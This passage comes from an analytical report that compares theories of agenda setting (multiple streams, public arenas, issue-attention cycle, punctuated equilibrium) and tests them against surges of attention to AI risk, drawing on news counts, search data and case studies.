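When a problem opens the window, officials want it addressed, and the entrepreneur has to show that a proposal would do that. *COVID-19 and the second exams fiasco across the UK* describes an extreme case. British schools closed in March 2020, and the governments of the UK's four nations had only weeks to replace school exams. They saw two feasible options: teacher-assessed grades, or grades standardized by an algorithm to limit inflation. They chose the algorithm, and when it failed in August, they switched within days to the teachers' grades because there was no third option. Even with intense attention on the problem, the governments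 could choose only from the options available.

When politics opens the window, for example through a change of government, the entrepreneur needs to find a problem that makes a favored proposal look like a way to meet the new leaders' existing commitments. Sometimes politicians create the problem themselves. *Public health policy and walking in England* traces a window that followed London's successful bid for the 2012 Olympics. The government promised that the Games would make people more active, set a target of two million people, and then had to find programs that could reach it. Two organizations, including the public body Natural England, convinced officials that walking was the way to meet the target.

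Windows are also more predictable than the garbage can model suggests. Michael Howlett tested Kingdon's ideas in Canada and found that windows following regular events such as elections were far more common than random ones, which seemed rare. Advocates can therefore prepare for many windows by checking when elections and budgets are due, though evidence from one country can't show how often this works elsewhere.

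### Why windows close

Kingdon gave several reasons why a window closes, and each should leave different evidence.

| Why the window closes | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| People feel they have dealt with the problem | Officials point to a new law, agency or agreement as a reason to move on |
| They fail to get action and give up | Sponsors stop reintroducing bills, and campaigners turn to other causes |
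| The event that opened the window passes | Interest in the event falls while proposals are still waiting |
| Key people change | A sympathetic minister, official or committee leader leaves |
| No proposal was ready | Officials ask for studies, or supporters divide among rival plans |

The rival plans in the last row come from a summary of Kingdon published by Commons Library, a website for campaigners. In that summary, the difficulty is that no single alternative emerges, so policymakers can miss a window when they have too many proposals as well as when they have too few.

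A window can close for any of these reasons without the public learning what a solution would cost. Officials often feel they have addressed a problem once they have passed a law or made an administrative decision, whether or not it works, so people may wrongly think that government has dealt with it. After a surge of concern about AI risk, voluntary promises from the leading companies could close the window for a law.

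The reason a window closed also affects what advocates can do next. If no proposal was ready, they can write one before the next window. If officials think the problem is solved, advocates need evidence that the existing policy is failing, which may take years to appear.

A success can also open a window in a neighboring policy area. Kingdon called this spillover and observed that politicians who have won with one formula want to use it again. Congress, for example, deregulated the airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980. But spillover doesn't fully explain the trucking law. Mucciaroni points out that fuel prices had risen sharply in the mid-1970s, and that farmers, manufacturers and other businesses that shipped goods by truck had joined liberal consumer groups to push for deregulation. To show spillover, an analyst needs evidence, beyond the order of the laws, that the earlier victory changed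 what politicians were willing to try.

### From the agenda to a decision

Kingdon wrote mainly about how subjects reach the agenda. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption, when a government formally chooses one of the competing proposals, as a separate phase. In *Kingdon à la Carte*, Howlett, McConnell and Perl ask what happens to the streams once a problem is on the formal agenda, and doubt that three streams are enough to explain the rest of the process.

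One account, described by Herweg and colleagues, divides the process into two windows. In the agenda window, a policy entrepreneur tries to get a proposal onto the list of things the government might decide. If that succeeds, a decision window opens, in which an elected leader, such as a minister, tries to assemble a majority. The leader can offer concessions, combine the proposal with others in a package, or present it more attractively. These methods may change the proposal a great deal, so the law that passes can differ from what the entrepreneur wanted.

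The division helps explain how a surge can produce many bills and few laws. A frightening event may be enough to open the agenda window even when there aren't enough votes for a decision. The division also allows for later windows. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, note several studies in which governments adopted vague solutions, which may mean that someone has to join the streams again when the details come up, perhaps at another level of government. (This is Michael Jones, not Baumgartner's co-author Bryan Jones.) A law that required an agency to write safety standards for AI would leave much of the policy to be contested again inside the agency.

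### An example: diabetes care in Ireland

*Developing recommendations to improve the quality of diabetes care in Ireland* (Mc Hugh, Perry and colleagues, 2014) used the framework to study a reform that stalled. In 2006 the Health Service Executive, which runs Ireland's public health services, set up an expert group to advise it on diabetes. The Executive approved the group's proposals in 2008, but most of the expected changes did not happen.

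Diabetes had come to be seen as a problem gradually, as evidence of rising costs and serious complications built up, and not because of any single event. Ireland also compared badly with its neighbors. In 2005, 11 of the European Union's 25 members had a national plan or framework for diabetes, and Ireland did not.

Specialists had been recommending eye screening, better foot care and patient education for years, and by 2008, according to one member of the group, three separate processes were "saying the same thing". The group put national eye screening first because it had the best chance of success, though members did not consider it the greatest need. Supporters had already worked out its staffing, structure and purchasing, so it met Kingdon's tests of feasibility and acceptability.

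The politics looked favorable because the body that would have to carry out the reforms had created the group. But Ireland entered a recession in 2008. The government froze recruitment in the health service in 2009, and the Executive's funding fell by 22 percent between 2009 and 2013. Managers' support waned, and the health service was repeatedly reorganized. The group had neither the authority nor a dedicated budget to continue alone. Officials had also hoped that the work on diabetes would lead to programs for other chronic diseases, so its failure may have prevented spillover into those areas.

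To use the same steps on another case, a reader can first find out who regarded the condition as a problem and why. The reader can then list the proposals that existed before attention rose, check who had the power and motive to adopt them, and look for the person who tried to connect them. The last step is to date the change that opened or closed the window. In Ireland, the problem and the proposals were still there in 2009, but the money and managers' support had gone.

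The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from documents and interviews with 14 members of the expert group, who had reason to blame outside events rather than their own recommendations. The recession did happen, but the study cannot show that the reforms would have gone ahead without it.

### Does the framework fit any outcome?

Mc Hugh and colleagues conclude that the policy window in Ireland "remained closed". Another analyst could say that a window opened in 2006, led to an official decision in 2008 and then closed. Both descriptions fit the facts, and critics consider this flexibility the framework's main weakness.

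Mucciaroni argues that the framework as a whole is not falsifiable, because no evidence could prove it wrong. An agenda is by definition a list of things that decision-makers consider problems, so nothing can get onto it unless someone recognizes a problem. A proposal also cannot succeed if the people with power over it block it. If analysts infer favorable politics from a law's passage and unfavorable politics from its failure, every outcome will confirm the framework.

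The Swedish study by Guldbrandsson and Fossum shows how this can happen. They asked managers in three municipalities to choose nine child health measures that were already running, then looked for the three streams in each measure's history. They found all three in eight of the nine cases. But they had already counted the policy stream as present in every case because the measures existed, and they included no failed proposals for comparison. The ninth case, a program of sports contests dating from the early 1960s, had no triggering problem that anyone could recall. Read strictly, it is evidence against the claim that all three streams are necessary, but Guldbrandsson and Fossum suggested that it might instead reflect the importance of persistence.

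Mucciaroni also thinks the framework is better at explaining when an agenda changes than why. Poverty stayed off the American agenda for decades because people believed nothing could be done about it or that the poor were to blame. A theory of passing events and short windows explains little about beliefs that last for generations or institutions that keep some proposals out permanently.

He also doubts that the streams are separate. Tax loopholes that Congress created in 1981 cost the government a lot of revenue, and by the mid-1980s both parties had members who wanted to close them. Here, a policy produced a problem, which then changed the politics. A survey about preventing violence in Texas schools found that the same people worked on both problems and solutions. Herweg and colleagues reply that independence is a conceptual device, and that the streams only need to flow as if they were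 independent. This makes the framework easier to use but protects the assumption from contrary evidence.

These problems persist even though the framework is popular. Cairney and Jones report that a review found 311 applications of the framework in work published since 2000, of which only 39 stated clear hypotheses. They attribute this partly to the framework's ease of use, since a researcher can produce a publishable case study after reading one book, or a couple of its chapters. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles that cited the main works on the framework between 2014 and 2022, but only 334 were described in their abstracts as applying it.

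Defenders have responded by agreeing on shared hypotheses and ways to measure the main concepts. This is a better answer than pointing to the number of studies, because studies can then contradict one another. For example, Howlett's test of routine windows could have had the opposite result, so parts of the framework can fail even if the whole is hard to refute.

### Governments without competitive elections

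The most detailed set of hypotheses, 16 from Herweg and colleagues, concerns non-democracies, where public moods and changes of government less obviously matter. Where censorship is strict, they expect problem brokers to come mostly from the bureaucracy and the leader's circle. A proposal that the leader is unlikely to approve should seldom reach the agenda, while one of the leader's favorite projects may get there even if it is unaffordable or impractical. The more a problem threatens the leader's position or the regime's stability, the more likely it should be to open a window. These expectations matter for AI because China is one of its leading developers.

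Some of the hypotheses are easier to test than others. Case studies of Belarus, Russia and China have found that independent organizations sometimes act as policy entrepreneurs, so researchers can check whether this becomes rarer as controls tighten. In China, opposition from the property industry and local governments twice blocked a reform of urban demolition policy, which fits the expectation that proposals do better when important interests don't oppose them. The hypothesis that autocrats pay more attention to conditions they consider politically relevant is close to circular, unless someone can measure what a leader considers relevant independently of what the leader pays attention to.

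### Testing the framework on AI risk

For the AI surges too, an analyst has to record what officials saw as the problem, which proposals were ready and who held power before looking at what government did. If Kingdon is right, measures adopted soon after a peak should mostly be ones that specialists had discussed for years. A radical measure that passed without that history would be evidence against his theory. It would be less of a problem for Baumgartner and Jones, who think that a venue with no commitment to existing policy can accept a new idea without much softening up.

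Repeated failures would also be informative if they happened when officials accepted AI risk as a serious problem, a workable proposal was available, the government was sympathetic and a capable policy entrepreneur was pushing for action. One such failure proves little, because Kingdon never claimed that a window would guarantee a law. But if proposals kept failing under these conditions and succeeded just as often without them, the three streams would not explain the timing of AI policy.

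## How does the public arenas model explain which problems win attention?

Kingdon treated recognizing a problem as one of the things that must come together before policy changes. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk were more interested in how problems win recognition, since most never do. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource and describes how problems compete for it.

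Hilgartner and Bosk defined a social problem as a condition that people publicly call a problem. By this definition, a harmful condition that nobody discusses is not a social problem. A problem can also drop out of public discussion even if the condition hasn't improved. Downs had noticed the same gap between public alarm and actual conditions, but he explained it by how the public reacts to each problem, while Hilgartner and Bosk explained it mainly by what else was competing for attention at the time.

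### Arenas and their limits

This competition takes place in public arenas. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Maratea, 2008) follows Hilgartner and Bosk in listing arenas such as legislatures, courts, the news media, films, religious organizations, professional societies and private foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can attend to at once. A newspaper has only so much column space, a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation has only so much money to give away.

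Hilgartner and Bosk thought individuals also have limited time, money and "surplus compassion" for causes beyond their immediate concerns. Doubling the size of a newspaper therefore doesn't double the number of problems its readers care about.

If the public arenas model is right, the number of prominent problems depends on the capacity of the arenas, not on the amount of harm in the world. Hudson, in *Celebrity status*, quotes Geels and Penna's summary of the resulting hierarchy. A few problems have celebrity status, a larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups keep them alive, and most stay on the margins. A surge would move AI risk into the top group. Afterward, the issue could settle in the middle group for years if enough specialists were still working on it.

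Competition also occurs within a single subject, as *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States* notes in its outline of the model. In Hilgartner and Bosk's example, people can blame road deaths on drunk drivers, unsafe cars, badly designed highways or a lack of public transport, and each definition makes a different party responsible. *Political prioritization and the competing definitions of adolescent pregnancy in Kenya* applies the model to similar competition over teenage pregnancy. The 2023 argument over whether to worry about extinction or about AI's present-day harms was a competition of this kind.

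### What arenas select

Hilgartner and Bosk's principles of selection are the features that help a problem win space. Maratea lists five, while *Junk News Bubbles* (Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues, 2020) lists four because it combines culture with politics.

Drama strongly affects which problems win attention. In *‘It doesn’t happen how you think, it is very complex!’*, a study of how India sets priorities among diseases that animals pass to people, an academic said that anthrax deaths cause an outcry, while brucellosis might not, although it does far more harm overall. A district official explained that people complain to their leaders when many animals die at once, but may not notice a disease that slowly disables them. Other officials in the study agreed, though these are opinions about what influences officials, not measurements of spending.

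Warnings become less dramatic when repeated, so advocates also need novelty. Once an arena is saturated with similar warnings, another adds little, even if it is better founded than the first. Advocates seeking attention for AI risk therefore need new material, such as a different kind of evidence, an unexpected person to give the warning or a recent event to attach it to.

A problem is also more likely to win attention if it fits widespread cultural concerns and if powerful political or economic interests adopt it. Films have made the idea of machines turning on people familiar, which helps AI risk get attention but also makes it easy to dismiss as science fiction.

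Finally, each arena has its own schedule. A newspaper needs stories every day, a legislature works around sessions and elections, and a court may take years to decide a case. This is one reason news coverage and hearings peak at different times, since scheduling a witness for a hearing takes longer than phoning one for a story.

### How success spreads

Hilgartner and Bosk called the people who promote and deal with problems in the arenas "operatives". On environmental issues they include campaigners, industry public relations staff, legislative aides, lawyers, regulators and specialist reporters. They supply one another with material. A committee's hearing gives reporters a story, the story may persuade a foundation to pay for research, and the research gives the committee a reason to hold another hearing. Experienced operatives know what people in other arenas want and shape their claims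 accordingly.

Opponents help each other keep a problem prominent, even if neither side is winning. When an industry denies that its product is dangerous, campaigners have something to answer and reporters have a conflict to cover.

Baumgartner and Jones described similar positive feedback, but they focused mainly on which institutions ended up with authority over an issue. Hilgartner and Bosk focused more on why attention stops growing, which they attributed to arenas filling up, rival problems appearing, and operatives running out of new ways to dramatize an issue.

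### Why they rejected stages

Since the 1940s, sociologists had written "natural histories" of social problems, in which a problem passes through stages from discovery to decline. Downs's cycle has the same form. Hilgartner and Bosk thought an orderly succession of stages was too crude, because problems develop in different ways and can be in several stages at once.

AI risk could be old news to newspaper editors in the same month that a state legislature first takes it up and foundations renew their grants for research on it. It would then have no single stage, so an analyst has to assess how much attention the problem is getting in each arena.

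Defenders of Downs can loosen his sequence of stages. An article about Rice's whale, *Discovering the world’s most endangered great whale species did not advance an issue-attention cycle in news media*, reports that some issues repeat the stages of alarm and cost realization several times before interest declines. It also cites researchers who think broad topics such as climate change can stay on the public agenda indefinitely. With these changes, the cycle fits more cases but predicts much less.

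### An arena with ten slots

Suppose a weekly news program has room for ten reports, and its editors divide them among problems in proportion to how dramatic each problem seems. If they score a town's contaminated water at 40 and all other problems together at 60, the water gets four reports and the other problems share six.

Then a war breaks out, and the editors score it at 100. The scores now add up to 200, so the war gets five of the ten slots, the water gets two and the other problems get three. Coverage of the water has halved, although the water is as dirty as before and the editors find it just as dramatic.

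Coverage can fall by the same amount without a war. If viewers have heard the story too often and its score drops from 40 to 15, the scores add up to 75. The water again gets two reports, but the other problems now get eight. If someone then discovers that the contamination slows children's development, this new definition of the problem makes the story dramatic again and restores its score to 40, even though the water is no dirtier.

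| Situation | Reports on the water | Reports on other problems | Reports on the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| A war breaks out | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| No war, but the drama wears out | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| A new definition restores the drama | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Coverage of the other problems shows whether a rival displaced the story or its drama wore out. A rival takes space from nearly all of them, while a worn-out story leaves them more space. Counting reports is less useful for telling worn-out drama from Downs's explanation. If viewers had turned away because clean water would double their bills, the counts could look just like those in the third row.

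The COVID-19 pandemic was close to a real test of displacement. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that found less discussion of climate change on Twitter and in the news after the pandemic began. One found much stronger evidence for a limited supply of attention than for a limited supply of worry. Another found that attention to climate change later recovered toward its earlier level. That recovery fits the idea that the pandemic displaced climate change better than the idea that the public had discovered the cost of climate policy, since the end of the emergency would not have made that policy cheaper.

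Castaldo and colleagues built a mathematical version of the model in which problems rise and fall with no change in their severity. Each item's share of attention changes in three steps:

1. The model adds the item's last change, multiplied by a "trendiness boost" α, and a small random amount. The new share is the current share + α × (current share − previous share) + a random change.
2. If the result is below zero, a new item with no attention replaces the old one.
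3. The model divides every share by the total, so that they again add up to 100 percent.

With α at 2, an item that has just risen from 10 to 15 percent gains about another 10 points in the next round. No item can go above 100 percent, so growth must eventually stop, and the same rule then doubles each loss. An item with all the attention might lose 2 points by chance, and it will keep declining even if nobody gets bored or learns anything about the cost. Its next losses are 4, 8, 16 and 32 points, so its share falls from 98 percent to 94, 86, 70 and 38, and then it disappears.

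When Castaldo and colleagues raised α in their simulations, items peaked higher and disappeared sooner. They call their model a toy model and didn't fit it to data. They treat outside events as random noise and leave out operatives and the links between arenas. They also assume that total attention is fixed, so the model can't be evidence that one problem's gain is always another's loss.

### Global warming after the summer of 1988

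Hilgartner and Bosk published their model in 1988, the year global warming became a prominent public issue in the United States. Ungar (1992) used global warming to extend the model in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*. Scientists' claims about warming had attracted little public attention until the extraordinary heat and drought of summer 1988 created what he called a social scare. He concluded that environmental claims do best when they "piggyback" on dramatic real events.

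Before 1988, global warming had much the same disadvantage as AI risk. According to Spencer Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics, the harm seemed distant and uncertain. Environmental groups such as the Sierra Club had known about it since the early 1970s but gave it little attention, because it was not a "back yard" issue that would get people to act.

The drought gave people a direct experience that they could connect to the scientists' claims, although it did not increase the long-term danger and a single hot summer is weak evidence of a changing climate. An event can therefore raise attention to AI risk if people see it as a sample of the danger, even if it is nowhere near a catastrophe.

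However, drama was not enough to win attention without an agreed definition of the problem. According to Weart's history for AIP, a run of droughts in the 1970s had also suggested that people were damaging the climate, but experts were then still debating whether pollution would warm the planet or bring on an ice age. By 1988 scientific opinion had settled on warming, and a few outspoken scientists used the hot summer to tell the public about it.

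Ungar found that audiences became less receptive once concern about the drought eased. Demands for action weakened, and discussion of the issue moved in other directions. This fits Hilgartner and Bosk's account of how a problem's drama wears out. But if a problem needs an event like the drought to become famous, operatives have less control over its rise than their model suggests. Ungar studied only one problem, so his work can't show how often claims succeed without such an event.

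### Do digital arenas make more room?

The internet removed the limit on column space but gave readers no more time, so problems still had to compete for attention, as the model assumes. Maratea examined this competition when blogs were new. The number of blogs grew from about 50 in 1999 to at least 2.4 million five years later, and they made it faster and cheaper for outsiders to publicize a problem. But almost 90 percent of blogs received fewer than 100 hits a day, while a few received more than 100,000. Journalists concentrated on these few, and most claims still needed the traditional media to reach a large audience.

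Social media platforms rank content in ways that favor whatever is becoming popular, which corresponds to a high α in Castaldo and colleagues' model. They looked for its effects in 60 French YouTube channels, treating each channel as an arena and each video as a problem. Videos from the public radio station France Culture rarely took more than 10 percent of their channel's views even in their best hour, but many lasted through most of their first week. Videos from the Russian state-owned Sputnik France often took 20 percent or more but rarely lasted beyond two or three days. This matches the simulations, where higher peaks also came with shorter lives. The comparison is loose, though, because videos compete mainly with those on other channels.

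Kalashi and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether attention is fixed. They analyzed 645.5 million reposts on the social network Bluesky before and after the war between Iran, the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026. They found that total attention was elastic. Many people who had rarely reposted about conflicts became active, and users who reposted more about the new war also tended to repost more about other subjects.

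Among 849,032 users tracked throughout, the average share of reposts about the new war rose by 2.2 percentage points in its first three months. The share about Israel and Palestine, a closely related conflict, also rose slightly. The share about other political subjects fell by 3.9 points, more than the war gained, and fell a little further in the next three months even as interest in the war declined. Something other than the war must therefore have caused some of the loss among other political subjects, perhaps a general drift away from politics, since the share of non-political posts rose in both periods.

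Bluesky's users are not a representative sample of the public, and reposting is only one kind of attention. Even so, the ten-slot example needs to change to reflect these results. A new problem takes space from unrelated problems but may increase attention to related ones. News about faked videos or lost jobs could raise attention to AI risk if people see these problems as part of the same subject, but could crowd it out if people see them as competing problems.

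### From attention to government decisions

Legislatures, agencies and courts are also arenas in Hilgartner and Bosk's model, which partly answers the objection that a theory of attention explains little about what governments do. When a committee gives one of its few hearing slots to AI risk, part of the government is making a choice that the model's principles of selection help explain.

The public arenas model is weaker at explaining the policy decisions that follow attention. A bill needs a majority, and an agency needs legal authority and a budget. The model includes no votes, vetoes or bargaining, so it cannot explain why two problems with equal attention lead to very different laws. Baumgartner and Jones offer institutional friction and policy venues as possible explanations, and Kingdon offers proposals and politics.

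Some researchers count policy decisions as attention. *The rise and fall of global health issues*, which applies a version of the model to COVID-19, notes that scholars use policy changes and budget commitments as signs that an issue is on the agenda. That is reasonable for describing an agenda, but if a new budget counts as attention, attention cannot also be the cause of that budget. To test the model on AI policy, an analyst has to measure news stories, searches and hearings separately from laws and spending, then check whether the laws and spending follow the attention.

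Many decisions also involve no public competition. Maratea uses the sociologist Joel Best's distinction between outsiders, who must win supporters and publicity, and insiders, whose ties to policymakers let them make their case in private. A large AI company can ask officials to change a rule without first persuading newspaper editors that the subject matters. If AI policy changed this way while other problems occupied the arenas, Hilgartner and Bosk's model could explain why few people noticed, but not why the officials agreed.

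## Where do the four accounts disagree, and what evidence can tell them apart?

The four accounts disagree less than they seem to, because each mainly explains something different. Downs explains how the public gains and loses interest in a problem. Hilgartner and Bosk explain which problems get a share of limited attention, Kingdon explains when governments make decisions, and Baumgartner and Jones explain the pattern of policy over decades.

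All four accounts could be right about the same surge, with each explaining part of what happens. Suppose a new AI system frightens people in a month with little other news, so newspapers give it a lot of space. A minister facing an election adopts a licensing plan that specialists wrote five years earlier. Voters then learn that licensing will delay products they want, and they lose interest. The licensing agency survives, and policy hardly changes for the next ten years.

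The four accounts conflict when they explain the same step. When attention falls, Downs expects the public to have learned what a solution would cost. Hilgartner and Bosk expect a rival problem to have taken the space or the warnings to have become stale. Kingdon adds that people may think the government has already dealt with the problem. The accounts also disagree about what comes before major policy changes. Baumgartner and Jones expect a new image of the issue and new institutions, while Kingdon thinks a change of government can be enough if a proposal is ready.

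### A simpler explanation to beat

Attention to AI risk may simply follow real developments, rising when AI systems become more capable or cause a serious incident and falling when little happens. If so, nobody would need a theory of stages, images, windows or arenas to explain the surges. This explanation is worth taking seriously for AI because the technology changes quickly, whereas Downs wrote about problems such as poverty that had existed for generations.

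The explanation is also hard to disprove. Someone releases a new AI system or reports a failure almost every month, so an analyst who starts from a peak in attention and looks backward will always find a cause. A fair test needs a list of advances and incidents that includes the ones people ignored. Tests of what AI systems can do can supply the advances, but incidents are harder to list. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, point out that many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, come from newspaper articles. Such a register will show more incidents when journalists are more interested in AI.

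Product launches cause a similar difficulty, because a launch can make an existing ability famous. To keep the benchmark distinct from the public arenas model, a launch should count as a real advance only if the system can do something earlier systems could not. If AI improves at a fairly even pace, attention that simply followed its progress would also rise evenly, so the benchmark would still need an explanation for the bursts.

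### The five accounts compared

| | Issue-attention cycle | Punctuated equilibrium | Multiple streams | Public arenas | Real developments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a surge? | A dramatic event alarms the public, which expects an easy solution | A new image of the issue spreads, and new venues take it up | An indicator, a focusing event or a change in politics brings the problem to officials | Advocates offer something new and dramatic when arenas have room | A more capable AI system or a serious incident |
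| What ends it? | The public learns what a solution would cost | Attention shifts, and specialists take over the issue again | Officials think they have acted, key people leave, the event passes, or no proposal is ready | Rival problems take the space, or the warnings lose their drama | Advances slow down and incidents stop |
| What does policy do after the peak? | New bodies survive with modest resources, and costly proposals stall | Policy settles into a new stable arrangement, or friction keeps the old one | It depends on which proposals were ready, and more change waits for another window | No clear prediction | Rules tighten or loosen as the evidence of danger changes |
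| What brings the issue back? | An occasional event, or a link to a more prominent problem | The losing side finds a new image and a new venue | A new problem, an election, or success in a neighboring policy area | New evidence, a surprising messenger, or space that a rival leaves | The next advance or incident |
| What would count against the account? | Interest falls before arguments about cost spread, or each revival is larger than the last | A major restriction passes with the same image and the same people in charge, or policy moves in regular, moderate steps | A radical measure passes although specialists had never discussed it, or ready proposals do no better under favorable politics | Attention falls with no rival in sight and while the warnings are still fresh | Attention rises without an advance or incident, or falls while they continue |

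The table makes the theories sound more definite than the original works do. Punctuated equilibrium, for example, is consistent with either a burst of policy or none. The policy cell for the public arenas model is nearly empty because the model leaves out votes and vetoes.

### Scoring rules for the three surges

Anyone who already knows how a surge ended can make almost any theory fit it. Fixing the rules before looking at the cases makes this harder.

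1. Date the peak separately in news coverage, searches, polls and government.
2. Use evidence about AI risk. Evidence about AI in general can suggest an explanation, but it can't earn a score.
3. Check the order of events. For Downs, arguments about cost must spread before interest falls. For Baumgartner and Jones, the new image and venues must come before the policy. For Kingdon, the proposal must be older than the surge. For Hilgartner and Bosk, the rival problem must rise as attention to AI risk falls. For the benchmark, the advance or incident must come before attention rises.
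4. Link a policy to a surge only if its drafts, sponsors or official records do so. Being adopted soon afterward is not enough.
5. Give an account +1 if it predicted what happened and at least one other account predicted something different. Give it −1 if the evidence contradicts it. Give it 0 if the evidence is missing, if every account predicted the same thing, or if the account makes no prediction.
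6. Score the start of the surge, its end, the policy that followed and the return of the issue separately, so that an account can earn at most 4 points per surge.

If a safety body created at a peak in attention survives, Downs's theory and Baumgartner and Jones's theory each get +1, so its survival can't tell the two apart. If the body also kept growing while evidence of danger weakened, that would distinguish both theories from the benchmark.

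Three surges are too few for these scores to prove much. If an account's predictions were random choices between two outcomes, all three would be right one time in eight. With five such accounts, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 49 percent. The surges are not independent either, since people who learned about AI risk in one may have organized the next. The order of events within each surge is therefore more informative than the final totals.

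### News about AI in general

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) has the longest news series. It counts articles that had AI as a main subject in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. Coverage was minimal until 2015, rose steadily from about 2016 and peaked in 2019. It then fell, with some fluctuations, before surging sharply in 2023.

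This series doesn't match the three surges in attention to AI risk. It has no obvious peak in 2014–2015, but it has one in 2019, which was not a surge year. An earlier count by Nguyen and Hekman found that media interest in AI nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, but it started very low and was still low in 2015.

The dip after 2019 is hard to explain if attention follows real developments, because AI kept advancing. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent text, and DeepMind's AlphaFold made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins. The COVID-19 pandemic began the same year, so a rival problem could plausibly have displaced AI. Another possible explanation is that journalists had become less impressed with AI. Vicsek and colleagues examined 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022 and found that more than half mentioned AI's shortcomings. Only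 a few mentioned a threat to human existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. A defender of the benchmark could say that attention follows the progress people notice, but then attention no longer depends on real developments alone.

Two studies measured the jump after OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) counted headlines in eight European and two American newspapers for six months on either side of the launch. The number rose from 273 before the launch to 1,409 after it, or 5.16 times as many. The search terms included the names of AI products, among them ChatGPT, so some of the increase reflects the arrival of a new name. New product names could explain all of the growth only if most of the later headlines named a product without mentioning AI.

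Positive sentiment in the headlines also fell by 26 percent, and negative sentiment rose by 59 percent. *An Alien in the Newsroom* combined several features of the wording into an index of "AI anxiety", meant to measure how far headlines present AI as an alien force, independent of humans. The index rose by 11 percent overall, with a rise of 61 percent in regional newspapers and a fall of 7 percent in national ones. If officials mostly read national newspapers, they may have seen many more stories about AI without seeing the tone become more anxious.

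*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites over the same twelve months. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a 6.4-fold increase, although the paper's summary calls it tenfold. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favor recent pages and so exaggerate the increase. Their sites were free to read, while the long American series covers three newspapers that charge readers. The jump appears in both, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one set of sources.

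### News about danger and AI risk

In the news articles Ryazanov and colleagues studied, roughly four-fifths of the increase in articles linking AI to danger came from the greater number of articles about AI, and only a fifth from a greater tendency to mention danger. They used software to find language about danger, including risk, deception, weapons and crime, in sentences that mentioned AI. The share of articles with such language rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Combined with their monthly averages, that means an increase from about 50 such articles a month to about 377. If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, there would still have been about 317.

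Two people also read 400 sentences containing danger language, half from before the launch and half from after it. The share that treated AI itself as the source of danger rose from 35 to 64 percent by one reader's count and from 31 to 67.5 percent by the other's. Much of this concerned fraud, abuse and other specific uses. The share describing broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to about 30 percent. That group is the closest to AI risk, but a vague reference to "the dangers of AI" could refer to many different dangers.

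News about harm from AI covers many subjects. Allaham and colleagues classified the harms reported in articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37.3 percent reported social, economic or environmental harms, 31.1 percent reported malicious use, and 20 percent reported problems with the safety, failures or limitations of AI systems. An article could fall into more than one group. The last group covers extinction and loss of control as well as chatbots that don't work well. Within it, right-leaning outlets tended to write about catastrophe and left-leaning outlets about unreliable products, so what people read could change while the total stayed the same.

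The count that comes closest to measuring coverage of AI risk is in Nerlich's *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023). On June 8, 2023, she searched the Nexis news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival or future. She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear increase from about 2017. About 200 were in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007. The 18 news sites published about as many articles on AI in general in two and a half months of early 2023 as she found in total. The two databases differ, but AI risk was clearly a small part of AI coverage for most of this period.

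Searching for her phrase misses some relevant articles and returns some irrelevant ones. In the 2014–2015 surge, Elon Musk called AI our biggest "existential threat", and an article that used only those words would not have matched. An article could also match just because it quoted someone from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened in 2012, regardless of what that person said about AI. Writers can also express the fear without either phrase. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research showing that newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

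Researchers could build a better series by counting several phrases, such as "existential threat", "human extinction" and "loss of control", and having people read a sample of articles from each year. They would also need to divide the counts by the total number of articles in the database, so that growth in the archive is not mistaken for rising concern. Without such a series, the news evidence for a surge in 2014–2015 is weak. Well-known people gave warnings in those years, but neither of the longer counts shows a clear peak then.

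### Web searches

Search counts measure what people look for themselves rather than what editors offer them. Ryazanov and colleagues used Google Trends to chart searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT" from October 2021 to October 2023, and both jumped after ChatGPT's launch. News articles increased at almost the same time, so it is hard to say which led the other.

Google Trends gives each term a relative score, up to 100 at its highest point, rather than a number of searches. Adding a very popular term to a chart can make a real rise in a less popular one look flat. A search for "AI" is also weak evidence of fear, because the person may want help with an essay. Searches for "AI extinction" or "AI takeover" would be more closely related to AI risk, but people may use other words in the next surge.

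### Does Congress follow the public?

Hearings and bills are the usual measures of congressional attention, though a member can introduce a bill that has no chance of passing. Both need the same sorting as news articles, because a bill that mentions AI might be about faked videos or military purchasing, and a hearing on competition with China might include a single question about losing control of AI.

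Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used a quicker signal, tweets by members of Congress. He compared 1,477 of their tweets about AI with about 4.9 million public tweets carrying the hashtag #AI and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to identify three ways of describing AI: as a source of economic innovation, an ethical and social issue, and a contest between countries.

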